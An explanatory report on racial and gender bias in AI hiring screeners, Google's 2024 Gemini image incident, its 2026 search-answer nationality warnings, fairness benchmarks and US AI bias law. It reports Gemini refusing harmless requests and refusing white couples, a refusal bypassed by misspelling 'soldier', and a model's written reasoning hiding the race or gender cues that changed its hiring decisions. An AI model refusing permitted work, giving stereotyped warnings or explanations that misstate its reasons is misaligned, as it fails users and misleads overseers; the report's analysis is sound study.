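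When Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from Meta's page, the models' bias in favour of Black applicants stayed about the same, so those phrases don't explain it. The wording of a job advert can also have an effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six open models played job seekers and rated their interest in adverts from 1 to 10. When the adverts used coded exclusionary language, the Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 for both men and women.

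The order of the candidates can distort any test that puts two of them in one prompt. If a model tends to choose the first résumé, and the woman's résumé comes first more often, the result will look like a preference for women. Rozado measured this positional bias alongside gender bias. Researchers can guard against it by presenting every pair in both orders. Order can't explain the results of Gao and colleagues, who gave their models one candidate at a time, or those of Wilson and Caliskan, who scored each résumé separately.

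The most common explanation for the preference for women and Black applicants is that alignment training overcorrects for the discrimination against these groups that models pick up from their training text. Consistent with this, models that favour Black names in the 2026 audit also tend to favour women, as they might if one kind of training shifted both preferences. The embedding models that preferred White and male names also fit this explanation, because they had been trained mainly to match texts, which would teach them little about which hiring decisions people approve of.

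The timing fits the alignment explanation less well, because Llama 2 and other models from 2023 already favoured women in the hiring questions that Gerszberg and colleagues asked, before the supposed reversal. OpenAI's models also moved from favouring White names to favouring Black names and then to no significant gap, which could mean that alignment methods improved or that the three models differ in other ways. A direct test would give the same résumés to one model before and after its alignment training. Gao and colleagues didn't do this, and they present alignment as a hypothesis.

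### When the bias favours a disadvantaged group

A model treats applicants unequally whether it rejects them for having White or male names or for having Black or female names. Gao and colleagues conclude that neither bias is desirable, because a screener should treat applicants equally regardless of race or gender. An applicant rejected for having a White or male name didn't cause the discrimination that others face and may have disadvantages that the name doesn't reveal.

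One argument for a screener that favours Black applicants considers the whole labour market. If many human employers call back fewer Black applicants, such a screener could bring their overall chances closer to equal. Danks and London's argument that a deliberate statistical bias can offset a moral one would apply here. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, also point out that recommendations favouring non-White candidates for high-status jobs could reduce or reverse existing disparities. And treating equal résumés equally doesn't help people whom earlier discrimination kept from getting the same qualifications.

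That argument supports a policy that somebody has deliberately designed, and set the size of, to offset a particular disadvantage. The biases in these studies do not reliably do that. Most of the models An and colleagues tested penalised Black men. In Japan, the preference for women appeared in all four jobs tested and was stronger for secretaries, a job with limited prospects that companies have long steered women into, than for nurses. The size and sometimes the direction of the bias also depend on which model an employer buys and how the prompt is worded. Someone who supports positive action therefore still has good reason to object to these screeners.

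### Removing race and gender inside the model

Hoffstedde and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling models in Japanese to ignore gender, and found that it did not meaningfully reduce the effect of gender overall. The effect shrank somewhat in GPT-4o and grew somewhat in Llama 3.3 70B.

Removing the name from the résumé eliminated nearly all of the effect, which was close to inevitable because only the name distinguished the male and female versions. Blanking out the name also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests. Real résumés contain other clues. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) mentions locations, word choice and education, and notes that an Amazon recruiting tool penalised graduates of women's colleges. Deleting every clue could also delete a candidate's achievements.

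Karvonen and Marks instead changed how the model processes the résumé. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space. The correction has three steps:

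1. Give the model many texts about people from each of two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, adjusted for how widely the activations vary and scaled to a length of one, is the direction u.
2. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint m.
3. When the model reads a new résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it alone:

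corrected v = v − (v · u − m) × u

If the White average lies at 4 along the race direction and the Black average at 2, the midpoint is 3. An activation at 3.7 moves down by 0.7, and one at 2.2 moves up by 0.8. Both end at 3, so later layers receive the same value for both along that direction. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer. Moving activations to zero would be simpler, but it made some models stop giving usable answers.

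The team compared this correction with four anti-discrimination prompts, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With the prompts, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by an average of about 2 percentage points in the simple test and 11 points after the researchers added Meta's details. With the internal correction, the gap in the realistic test fell close to zero. Across the four open models and all the scenarios, the remaining bias was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

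The correction also worked on clues to race that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. They had found it using invented scenarios that signalled race through names or explicit statements. For this test, they removed the names from real résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Morehouse or at a mostly White university such as Emory. The models favoured the candidates from Black colleges by up to 7.6 points, and the correction reduced the gap to 2.5 points or less in nearly all cases.

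Its side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.10 percentage points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.48, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.71. In settings where a model had shown no bias, the share of candidates it accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Reading a model's explanations is not a substitute for correcting its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning made ordinary comments on skills and experience and never mentioned race or gender.

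The internal correction was much more reliable than a prompt in these tests, but few employers could apply it themselves because it requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't give customers for their commercial models. The experiments also covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description. Correcting for caste or disability would require finding further directions, and a single direction between two groups' averages may not capture a hierarchy with many levels.

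### People who follow biased advice

Employers often respond to concerns about biased screening by keeping a person in charge of the decision. Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people in the US, who completed 1,526 usable rounds of résumé screening for 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were similarly qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Choosing three qualified candidates meant favouring one group by two to one.

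The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could set the level of bias. Some levels matched the behaviour of the three embedding models from the 2024 study, and others were more extreme or favoured non-White candidates. The table shows how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates.

| AI recommendations that went to White candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
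|---|---|---|
| No recommendations shown | 49% | 41% |
| Half | 49% | 54% |
| None | 9% | 14% |
| About a quarter | 25% | 23% |
| About three quarters | 75% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 85% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted extremely biased ones only slightly, whichever group the AI favoured. Those who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still changed their choices in some conditions. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who thought its advice was poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice.

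Some participants took an implicit association test about race and status before screening, as employees do in some workplace training. This appeared to make them about 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores also didn't help predict how they responded to the AI.

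The design probably encouraged people to follow the advice. The four candidates were similarly qualified, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie and lost nothing by following it. They came from an online panel, and many had little experience of hiring. A recruiter who knows the job and sees real differences between candidates might rely on the advice less. But recruiters also have to choose quickly among similar résumés, and in those cases a small bias in the recommendations could directly affect who is shortlisted.

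### Recommendations from a real vendor

All of these experiments simulate hiring, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of actual recommendations from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a separate classifier for each job, trained on current employees' results, decided whether to recommend them. The system was not generative and didn't read résumés.

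A US guideline flags a possible problem when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.62% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% and 14.74%. These disparities were not visible in the overall average, and they occurred even though the games contained no obvious information about race and the company tried to remove bias from each classifier.

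These findings don't directly concern language models, but they show how an audit can miss harm. Gao and colleagues also averaged their callback gap over thousands of postings, so a model with an average gap of zero could favour Black applicants for some jobs and White applicants for others. The difference between an average gap and gaps for particular jobs could also matter in court, since a US judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims over its screening software. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues note that companies are now building hiring tools on language models and agents.

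Reliance on one vendor also meant that the same people could be rejected everywhere they applied. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than they would be if each decision were independent. In the data from Kline and colleagues, where the employers didn't share a screening system, the rate of complete rejection was about as high as it would be if the decisions were independent.

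The rejected applicants were suitable for some jobs. When pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its classifiers, at least 52 recommended each person. But nobody applies to every job. In a simulation where people applied more widely within the kinds of jobs they might want, an applicant had to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

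## Google's image generator in 2024 and its search answers in 2026

Google builds and runs its own models, so it can change them, whereas an employer who buys a biased hiring tool seldom can. It has twice had to do so in public. In February 2024, after Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people, the generator ignored a historically relevant difference between groups and drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943. In August 2026, its search engine treated nationality as a sign of danger. It gave police phone numbers to people who typed that they were alone with an Algerian, but recommended Italian charm to those alone with an Italian.

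### Adding words to the user's prompt

OpenAI had tried to diversify its pictures before Google did. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022), the company announced a technique for prompts that mention a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

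OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but when users asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its wording, some of the signs read "black" or "female". The product had apparently added these words to the end of the prompt.

In this kind of prompt rewriting, the product changes the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. If the product detects that the prompt describes a person without giving a race or gender, it adds one, either at random or with the help of a language model. The generator then makes an image from the altered prompt, which the user may not see.

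Suppose a generator draws women in 3% of its pictures of firefighters, and the product adds "female" to a quarter of the prompts and "male" to another quarter. If the generator always obeys, the share of women becomes

0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 0% + 0.5 × 3% = 26.5%

Rewriting prompts doesn't change the generator, which still associates firefighters with men. Rewriting is therefore much quicker and cheaper than debiasing by training, and easy to adjust or switch off. But it depends on recognising prompts that already determine who should appear. "A US senator in the 1800s" doesn't mention race or gender, so it would pass the check and be rewritten, although nearly all of those senators were white men.

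### What Gemini drew, and Google's explanation

Google added an image generator to its chatbot on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. By 20 February users were sharing pictures of popes, Vikings and American Founding Fathers who were not white, or not men. Robertson (2024), in *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, reported that a request for a US senator from the 1800s returned pictures of what appeared to be Black and Native American women, which Gemini described as "diverse". The first woman entered the Senate in 1922, but two Black men served there in the 1870s, so an accurate set could have included Black men.

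Grant (2024) reported in *Google Chatbot's A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms* that Gemini first refused to draw German soldiers, then complied when the user misspelled "soldier". Grant also described refusals that depended on race. Gemini would draw a Black or Chinese couple, but when users asked for a white couple, it replied that it could not make pictures based on ethnicity or skin tone.

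Google admitted to inaccuracies in Gemini's historical pictures on 21 February and paused all new images of people the next day. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

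Raghavan defended the original aim. He said that because Google's users live all over the world, someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, may well want to see people of more than one ethnicity. But he said a user who asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the prompt describes.

In its statement, Google calls the method "tuning" and doesn't mention prompt rewriting. Mike Solana, editor of the publication Pirate Wires, later reported in *Google's Culture of Fear* (2024) that, according to Google employees, a smaller language model rewrote users' requests. It would turn a request for an auto mechanic into several prompts for mechanics of different races and genders. This fits the pictures and the word "diverse" in Gemini's replies, but Google's statement neither confirms nor rules it out.

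The pause lasted for months, as Gizmodo noted. Google began restoring pictures of people in late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers, but has not said in detail what it changed. Google's 2024 efforts to show a range of people had no visible effect on race in Balestrio's January 2026 test, where a newer Gemini model drew almost only people whom the software labelled as white.

### "I'm alone with"

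The 2026 incident concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the links in Google search. A version of Gemini writes them, drawing on web pages the search engine finds. Google also offers AI Mode, which answers searches in a conversation.

In France the story began with a video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) describes two searches from the video. For "I'm alone with an Italian", the overview recommended enjoying the Italian charm, but also trusting one's intuition if one felt unsafe. For "I'm alone with an Algerian", it gave the police number and the emergency text line in its second sentence. Both answers mentioned safety, but the one about the Algerian did so sooner and more urgently.

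Reports disagree about when this started. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) dates the video to 23 August and says users had been testing the phrase since that day, but it dates Google's public reply to 20 August. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026) puts the video in mid-August, but AI agents wrote that page and no person read it before publication. English-language complaints had begun by 20 August, the day *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) was published. It credits a Reddit user with the discovery. The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra came across an Instagram post about Muslims the same evening. The French video most likely came later and brought the story to a new audience.

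Tangermann and Christian repeated the searches themselves. "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call 911 in case of danger. The overview added that being alone with someone is a concern only if one feels threatened, before listing more emergency measures. Replacing "African" with "Indian" returned similar advice. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), which summarises their article, adds that "Pakistani" also drew a warning, while the advice for a Brit was to offer tea and remark on the weather.

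The search answers also differed by religion, at least in some searches. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced the warning for "muslim" but got nothing comparable for "christian" or "hindu". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots showing the warning about a Muslim beside an answer that called an Israeli "an individual, just like anyone else".

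The regional newspaper Charente Libre ran the longest published list of comparisons, using AI Mode in French and changing only the man's origin. Sébastien A. (2026), in *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police*, reports the answers:

| "I'm alone with a ..." | Google's answer |
|---|---|
| Moroccan | Asks whether the user feels threatened; gives the police number, the emergency text line and a helpline for women facing violence |
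| Algerian | Advises a well-lit place or an open shop and telling a relative; gives police and rescue numbers |
| Nigerian | Advises a public place or a room that locks; warns against sharing money, bank details or identity papers |
| Mexican | Asks whether the situation is romantic, friendly or professional |
| Spaniard | Offers help with conversation, work or flirting, and a Spanish sentence for proposing a coffee or a beer |
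| Salvadoran | Calls it an excellent chance to discover another culture; suggests talking about food, coffee or volcanoes |
| Frenchman | Imagines a romantic meeting or a first date |
| Corsican | Considers that the user may mean a Corsican breed of dog |

The Nigerian answer reflects a familiar stereotype about fraud, since nothing in the search concerned money. The feminine "seule" in the French search marks the speaker as a woman, which may explain the helpline for women and the romantic scenes.

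Other companies' models also showed the bias. Saliou's outlet, Next, tried the phrase on the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three answered more favourably about the Western nationalities tested than about several African ones, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. According to Hajdari, only Gemini responded to the bare statement. ChatGPT and Claude needed a direct question, which may itself suggest that the user is worried. The French site Numerama also repeated the comparison with several models and origins (Imperatrice, 2026, *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*).

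In its reply on X, Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and promised improvements. It added that results vary a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". Hajdari reports that by 26 August, Google responded to the same prompts by asking for context or replying in general terms. The overview about Muslims now described being alone with a Muslim as completely normal and safe.

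### What the tests established and what remains a guess

Google was right that the answers varied. Mitra expects them to differ by place, time and user, as search results often do, and says Google may sample from the model's possible answers instead of always giving the most likely one. One pair of screenshots is therefore weak evidence. People are also more likely to share pairs that differ strikingly than pairs that match.

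Random variation still can't account for the overall pattern. If warnings appeared by chance, equally often for every nationality, a test of five Western nationalities and five African or South Asian ones would rarely produce warnings for all five non-Western searches and none of the Western ones. The probability is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, whatever the rate of warnings. The real results were more mixed. Hajdari mentions that a search about a Haitian produced a reminder that nationality changes nothing, and the answer about the Salvadoran mentioned volcanoes. But several outlets, working in two languages, found differences in the same direction. None of the published comparisons shows how often each answer appeared over many repetitions, so the rate is unknown.

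The cause is much less certain. According to Shopifreaks, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. After Futurism contacted Google, the searches about nationalities gave neutral results, but one about a person from Virginia Beach, a US city, still gave the warning. That supports Google's explanation, since a stereotype about foreigners wouldn't account for the warning. However, "alone" appeared in both the Italian and Algerian searches. The flag may explain why search gave emergency advice at all, but something else must have made the advice depend on nationality.

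AI Overviews' older habit of treating search phrases as personal messages may have contributed. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, June 2026) describes a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and felt that the overview was flirting. A traditional search engine would look for pages containing the phrase. Replying to it as a personal message requires assumptions about who is writing and why, and "I'm alone with an Algerian" provides only one detail on which to base them.

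That detail could bring in stereotypes the model learned in training, which is the explanation Hajdari attributes to researchers on AI bias, or stereotypes from the web pages behind a particular overview. Next's results favour the first explanation, because models from three companies showed a similar bias. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026) likewise connects the incident with the harmful associations in StereoTales. Neither source shows what went wrong inside Google search. Finding out would require repeating each search many times, with and without the web pages, and replacing "alone with" by something harmless such as "having lunch with".

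It is also unclear what Google repaired. Islam Channel notes that the reassuring answer about Muslims also mentioned the controversy. Overviews draw on web pages, so by then the model may have been summarising news articles about its own earlier answers. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) suggests that the repair was incomplete. On 2 October this Russian outlet, which receives state funding, reported that Overviews gave friendly answers about being alone with a Belarusian but advised finding a crowded place or seeking help if the person was an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus. Answers about Uzbeks had changed from warnings to praise for their hospitality only in late September. The report does not state how many times each query was repeated, but its findings are consistent with evidence from StereoTales that many harmful associations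 appear in only some languages.

### When a difference between groups should matter

A common idea of fairness is that a model should answer the same way whichever group a prompt names. Most of the evidence on hiring comes from paired tests that rely on this idea. If Google had applied it everywhere, it would have avoided the answer about Algerians, but its image generator would still have drawn the senators wrongly.

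Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires telling groups apart, an ability they call difference awareness. US law, for example, makes men but not women subject to a military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. They also argue that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists, because only Muslims face that stereotype. The draft question is descriptive, meaning that facts settle it, while the question about harm is normative and depends on values.

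They separate both kinds from tests of correlation, which check whether a model links a group with some trait. A link between women and nursing could reflect a fact about the workforce, a view about who ought to be a nurse, or a stereotype, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. When a test has a factual or moral premise, it's clear what a right answer would be.

Their benchmark has eight sets of questions, four descriptive and four normative, and about 16,000 questions in all. In half of the questions the model should distinguish between groups, and in the other half it should not. It produces two scores:

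difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / all distinctions the model makes

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions of each kind. It correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of those that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that never distinguished between groups would score 0 on difference awareness. A model that always did, and picked the right group whenever there was one, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

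Wang and colleagues tested ten language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2. Some that scored as almost perfectly fair on older tests did much worse on the new ones. More capable models tended to have better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Adding an instruction to avoid bias, a standard remedy, often made models less likely to distinguish between groups even when the question called for it. The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction between the two abilities still applies.

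The benchmark covers only text, but the same reasoning works for Google's pictures:

| Request | Should the group change the answer? | What Google's product did |
|---|---|---|
| A US senator from the 1800s | Yes, because of historical fact | Largely ignored it |
| A white couple, or a Black couple | Only in who appears | Refused the white couple |
| Alone with an Italian, or an Algerian | Not in how dangerous the person is | Gave a much stronger warning about the Algerian |

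The images of senators show a lack of difference awareness, and the search answers show a lack of contextual awareness. Gemini's refusal to draw white couples also shows a lack of contextual awareness, because it made a distinction that nothing in the request justified. The 2024 incident therefore included both kinds of failure, and reducing the pressure for diversity would not have been enough to fix both.

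A rule to ignore nationality would not be enough for the search answers either, because a person's group is sometimes relevant. Someone alone with a Spanish speaker may want a useful Spanish phrase, and a host may want to know what food to offer a Muslim guest during Ramadan. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that instructing the model to ignore origin altogether might have made such answers worse. Asking the user for context, as Google's search reportedly did by 26 August, avoids this because the user can explain whether the problem is fear or an awkward silence.

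### Did the search answers reflect statistics?

Le Fil IA summarises an opinion piece whose title suggests that Gemini might be "less hypocritical than us". The piece presents the episode as a conflict between statistical accuracy and the risk of stigma. On this view, Google's model contained accurate information about the danger posed by certain groups, but politeness required withholding it.

For this to work, the answers would have to follow the actual risk, and they didn't do so consistently. A search about a Haitian produced a neutral answer while gangs controlled much of Haiti's capital. The answers recommended Salvadorans as company, though El Salvador had one of the world's highest murder rates in the 2010s. Virginia Beach, which drew the warning even after the repair, is among the safer large cities in the US. Crime in a country is also weak evidence about a particular person from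 it, especially one living abroad.

A model trained on text learns how often writers mention a nationality near words such as "attack" or "police", rather than learning crime rates directly. Crime reports may name a suspect's nationality more often when the suspect is foreign, much as photo captions point out when a mechanic is a woman. If so, the text would exaggerate the connection between foreigners and crime even if every report were accurate.

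Real differences in risk wouldn't justify the answers either. If 1 in 10,000 meetings with men from an invented country A led to violence, and 2 in 10,000 with men from an invented country B, a warning about country B alone would be needless in 9,998 of every 10,000 of those meetings. With equal numbers of meetings for each country, it would also miss a third of the violent ones.

A woman who tells a search engine that she is alone with a man may be frightened, and an unnecessary emergency number does her little harm. This is a more reasonable defence, but it supports showing the number whatever the man's nationality, or asking whether she feels safe. It doesn't justify responding with charm when the man is Italian, because he could be violent too. The unequal answers insulted Algerians, which is a representational harm, and could also have left some frightened users without prompt help.

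### Were the 2024 pictures political?

Gemini's pictures drew the opposite accusation, of bias against white people. Solana wrote in *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic* that the chatbot had "erased white people from human history". A US federal order later cited the incident as an example of ideology displacing accuracy.

Solana admits to ignoring the story at first, because many such screenshots come from people who work hard to trick a chatbot into saying something shocking. The misspelled request for a soldier partly fits that description, but any school pupil might type the request for a senator, so the fault was real and easy to trigger.

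It is harder to show that Google wanted those results. If the company had meant to flatter some groups at the expense of white people, it would have had no reason to depict those groups as Hitler's soldiers. A mechanical rule that adds diversity to nearly every picture of people would produce such images, because it would apply to soldiers of the Third Reich as well as to firefighters. The images of German soldiers are therefore better evidence of carelessness than of a plan to rewrite history.

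The refusals give the accusation more support. A model that was too cautious in general should also have refused requests for Black and Chinese couples, and Raghavan's statement doesn't explain why it refused requests for white ones. The model may have learned to associate requests for white people with racist requests, the kind of side effect that Edenberg and Wood fear for marginalised groups, but Google has published nothing that would confirm this. Users who asked for a white couple were treated unequally, even if nobody intended it.

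The critics are also right that Google had made a value judgment. No fact determines how many ethnicities should appear in a picture of someone walking a dog. Google chose a range because it has users everywhere, and it applied that choice without asking them. Leaving the generator alone would also have been a choice, since its pictures would have reflected whatever skew it had learned. A company can tell users when it has altered their prompt and let them undo the change.

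Google's search answers drew a similar complaint weeks before the controversy over nationalities. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that people compared the overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?" and found that they differed in style. Katie Miller, a former press secretary to the US vice president, called the response "peak woke". Google replied that the overview had picked up particular web pages, and that the Gemini chatbot didn't answer that way.

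Whether the two searches should get the same answer is largely a normative question, unlike the race of a nineteenth-century senator. Someone who believes that patients should never choose a doctor by race will want the same answer to both. Someone else may think that a Black patient who has faced discrimination has a reason to do so that a white patient usually lacks. But neither search includes the patient's race or motive, so approving one preference and condemning the other in an overview would require guessing both.

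## Laws for and against correcting model bias

Google decided for itself how to correct its pictures and search answers. Governments have since tried to make such decisions for companies, but they disagree about whether companies should correct bias. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to try to prevent discrimination by their AI systems. The US federal government believes much of that effort distorts the truth and has challenged the law in court. European Union law allows companies, under strict conditions, to process data on people's race or health to check whether a system is biased.

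### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 despite having reservations. The bill, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), defines algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a trait such as age, race or disability. Because the definition includes impact, a company could have broken the law without intending to treat anyone differently.

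The act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It therefore targeted allocational harm. The act would not have covered a stereotyped story unless somebody used it to make such a decision.

According to PPC Land (2026), the act required both developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained on, how they had tested for bias and what they had done about it. Deployers had to assess each system at least once a year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees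 were exempt from the assessments. A developer that met the act's documentation requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Colorado's AI act never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

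The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its complaint, it gave the example of a hiring algorithm that happens to favour applicants from mostly minority zip codes and so disadvantages white applicants. To avoid liability, the developer would have to make the algorithm more favourable to white people. Because the number of jobs is limited, this would make it less favourable to everyone else. The department argued that the state would therefore be forcing companies to discriminate by race to remove a disparity that nobody intended.

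The example shows that the act would have protected white applicants too. The example also assumes that the developer must adjust scores by race, but deleting the zip code might be enough. Someone would have to look at race to discover the disparity, but the algorithm wouldn't need to use race to rank applicants. The definition covers only "unlawful" impact, which arguably leaves out disparities that an employer can justify.

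The department's second objection was to an exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI's lawyers wrote, as quoted by Fox News, that the act separated "discrimination that Colorado disfavors and discrimination that Colorado favors". This objection is harder to answer, because the exemption did depend on the purpose of the unequal treatment. But it covered only widening the pool, such as by advertising a job to more people, and not choosing among those who applied. The legislature replaced the act before any court ruled on either objection.

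### What replaced it

The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, drops both the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and the yearly assessments (Ropes & Gray, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a deployer must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. They can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

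The reviewer must have the authority to override the system, look at the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the output. People may not be able to do this, since participants in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues closely followed biased recommendations. A request for review at least gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the system, which those participants didn't have.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to automated decisions. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A developer generally isn't liable when a customer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend or document.

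The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may not be able to enforce it then. In the xAI case, the court ordered him not to enforce the 2024 act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

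The attorney general has drafted detailed rules, which keep the January date. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on the Chamber's behalf, objects that a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind future enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups asked for stronger rules. As of December 2026, neither Colorado law is in force, and the one due to take effect in January doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

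### The federal orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It cites Google's pictures of historical figures as an example and sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

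The order binds agencies and affects companies only through their contracts. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and ask vendors for documents such as a model's acceptable-use policy and a summary of its training and limits. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, published a draft clause that would apply the principles to the AI it buys.

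A second order, in December 2025, targeted state laws and named Colorado's act as one that could "force AI models to produce false results". A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on agencies to challenge such laws. When the Justice Department intervened in the xAI case, an official used nearly the same words in its press release, condemning laws that "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias" (Justice Department, 2026).

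The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain within 90 days how federal law overrides state laws of this kind. The FTC took more than six months, publishing its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July. Public comments closed on 31 July, and no final version appears to have followed.

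Steptoe, a law firm, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) both lay out the FTC's reasoning:

1. Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems, so customers reasonably expect the most accurate output the technology allows.
2. A company that deliberately steers output toward some other goal, without telling customers, therefore deceives them, which federal law forbids.
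3. A wish to obey state law is no defence.
4. If a state law requires such deception, federal law overrides it.

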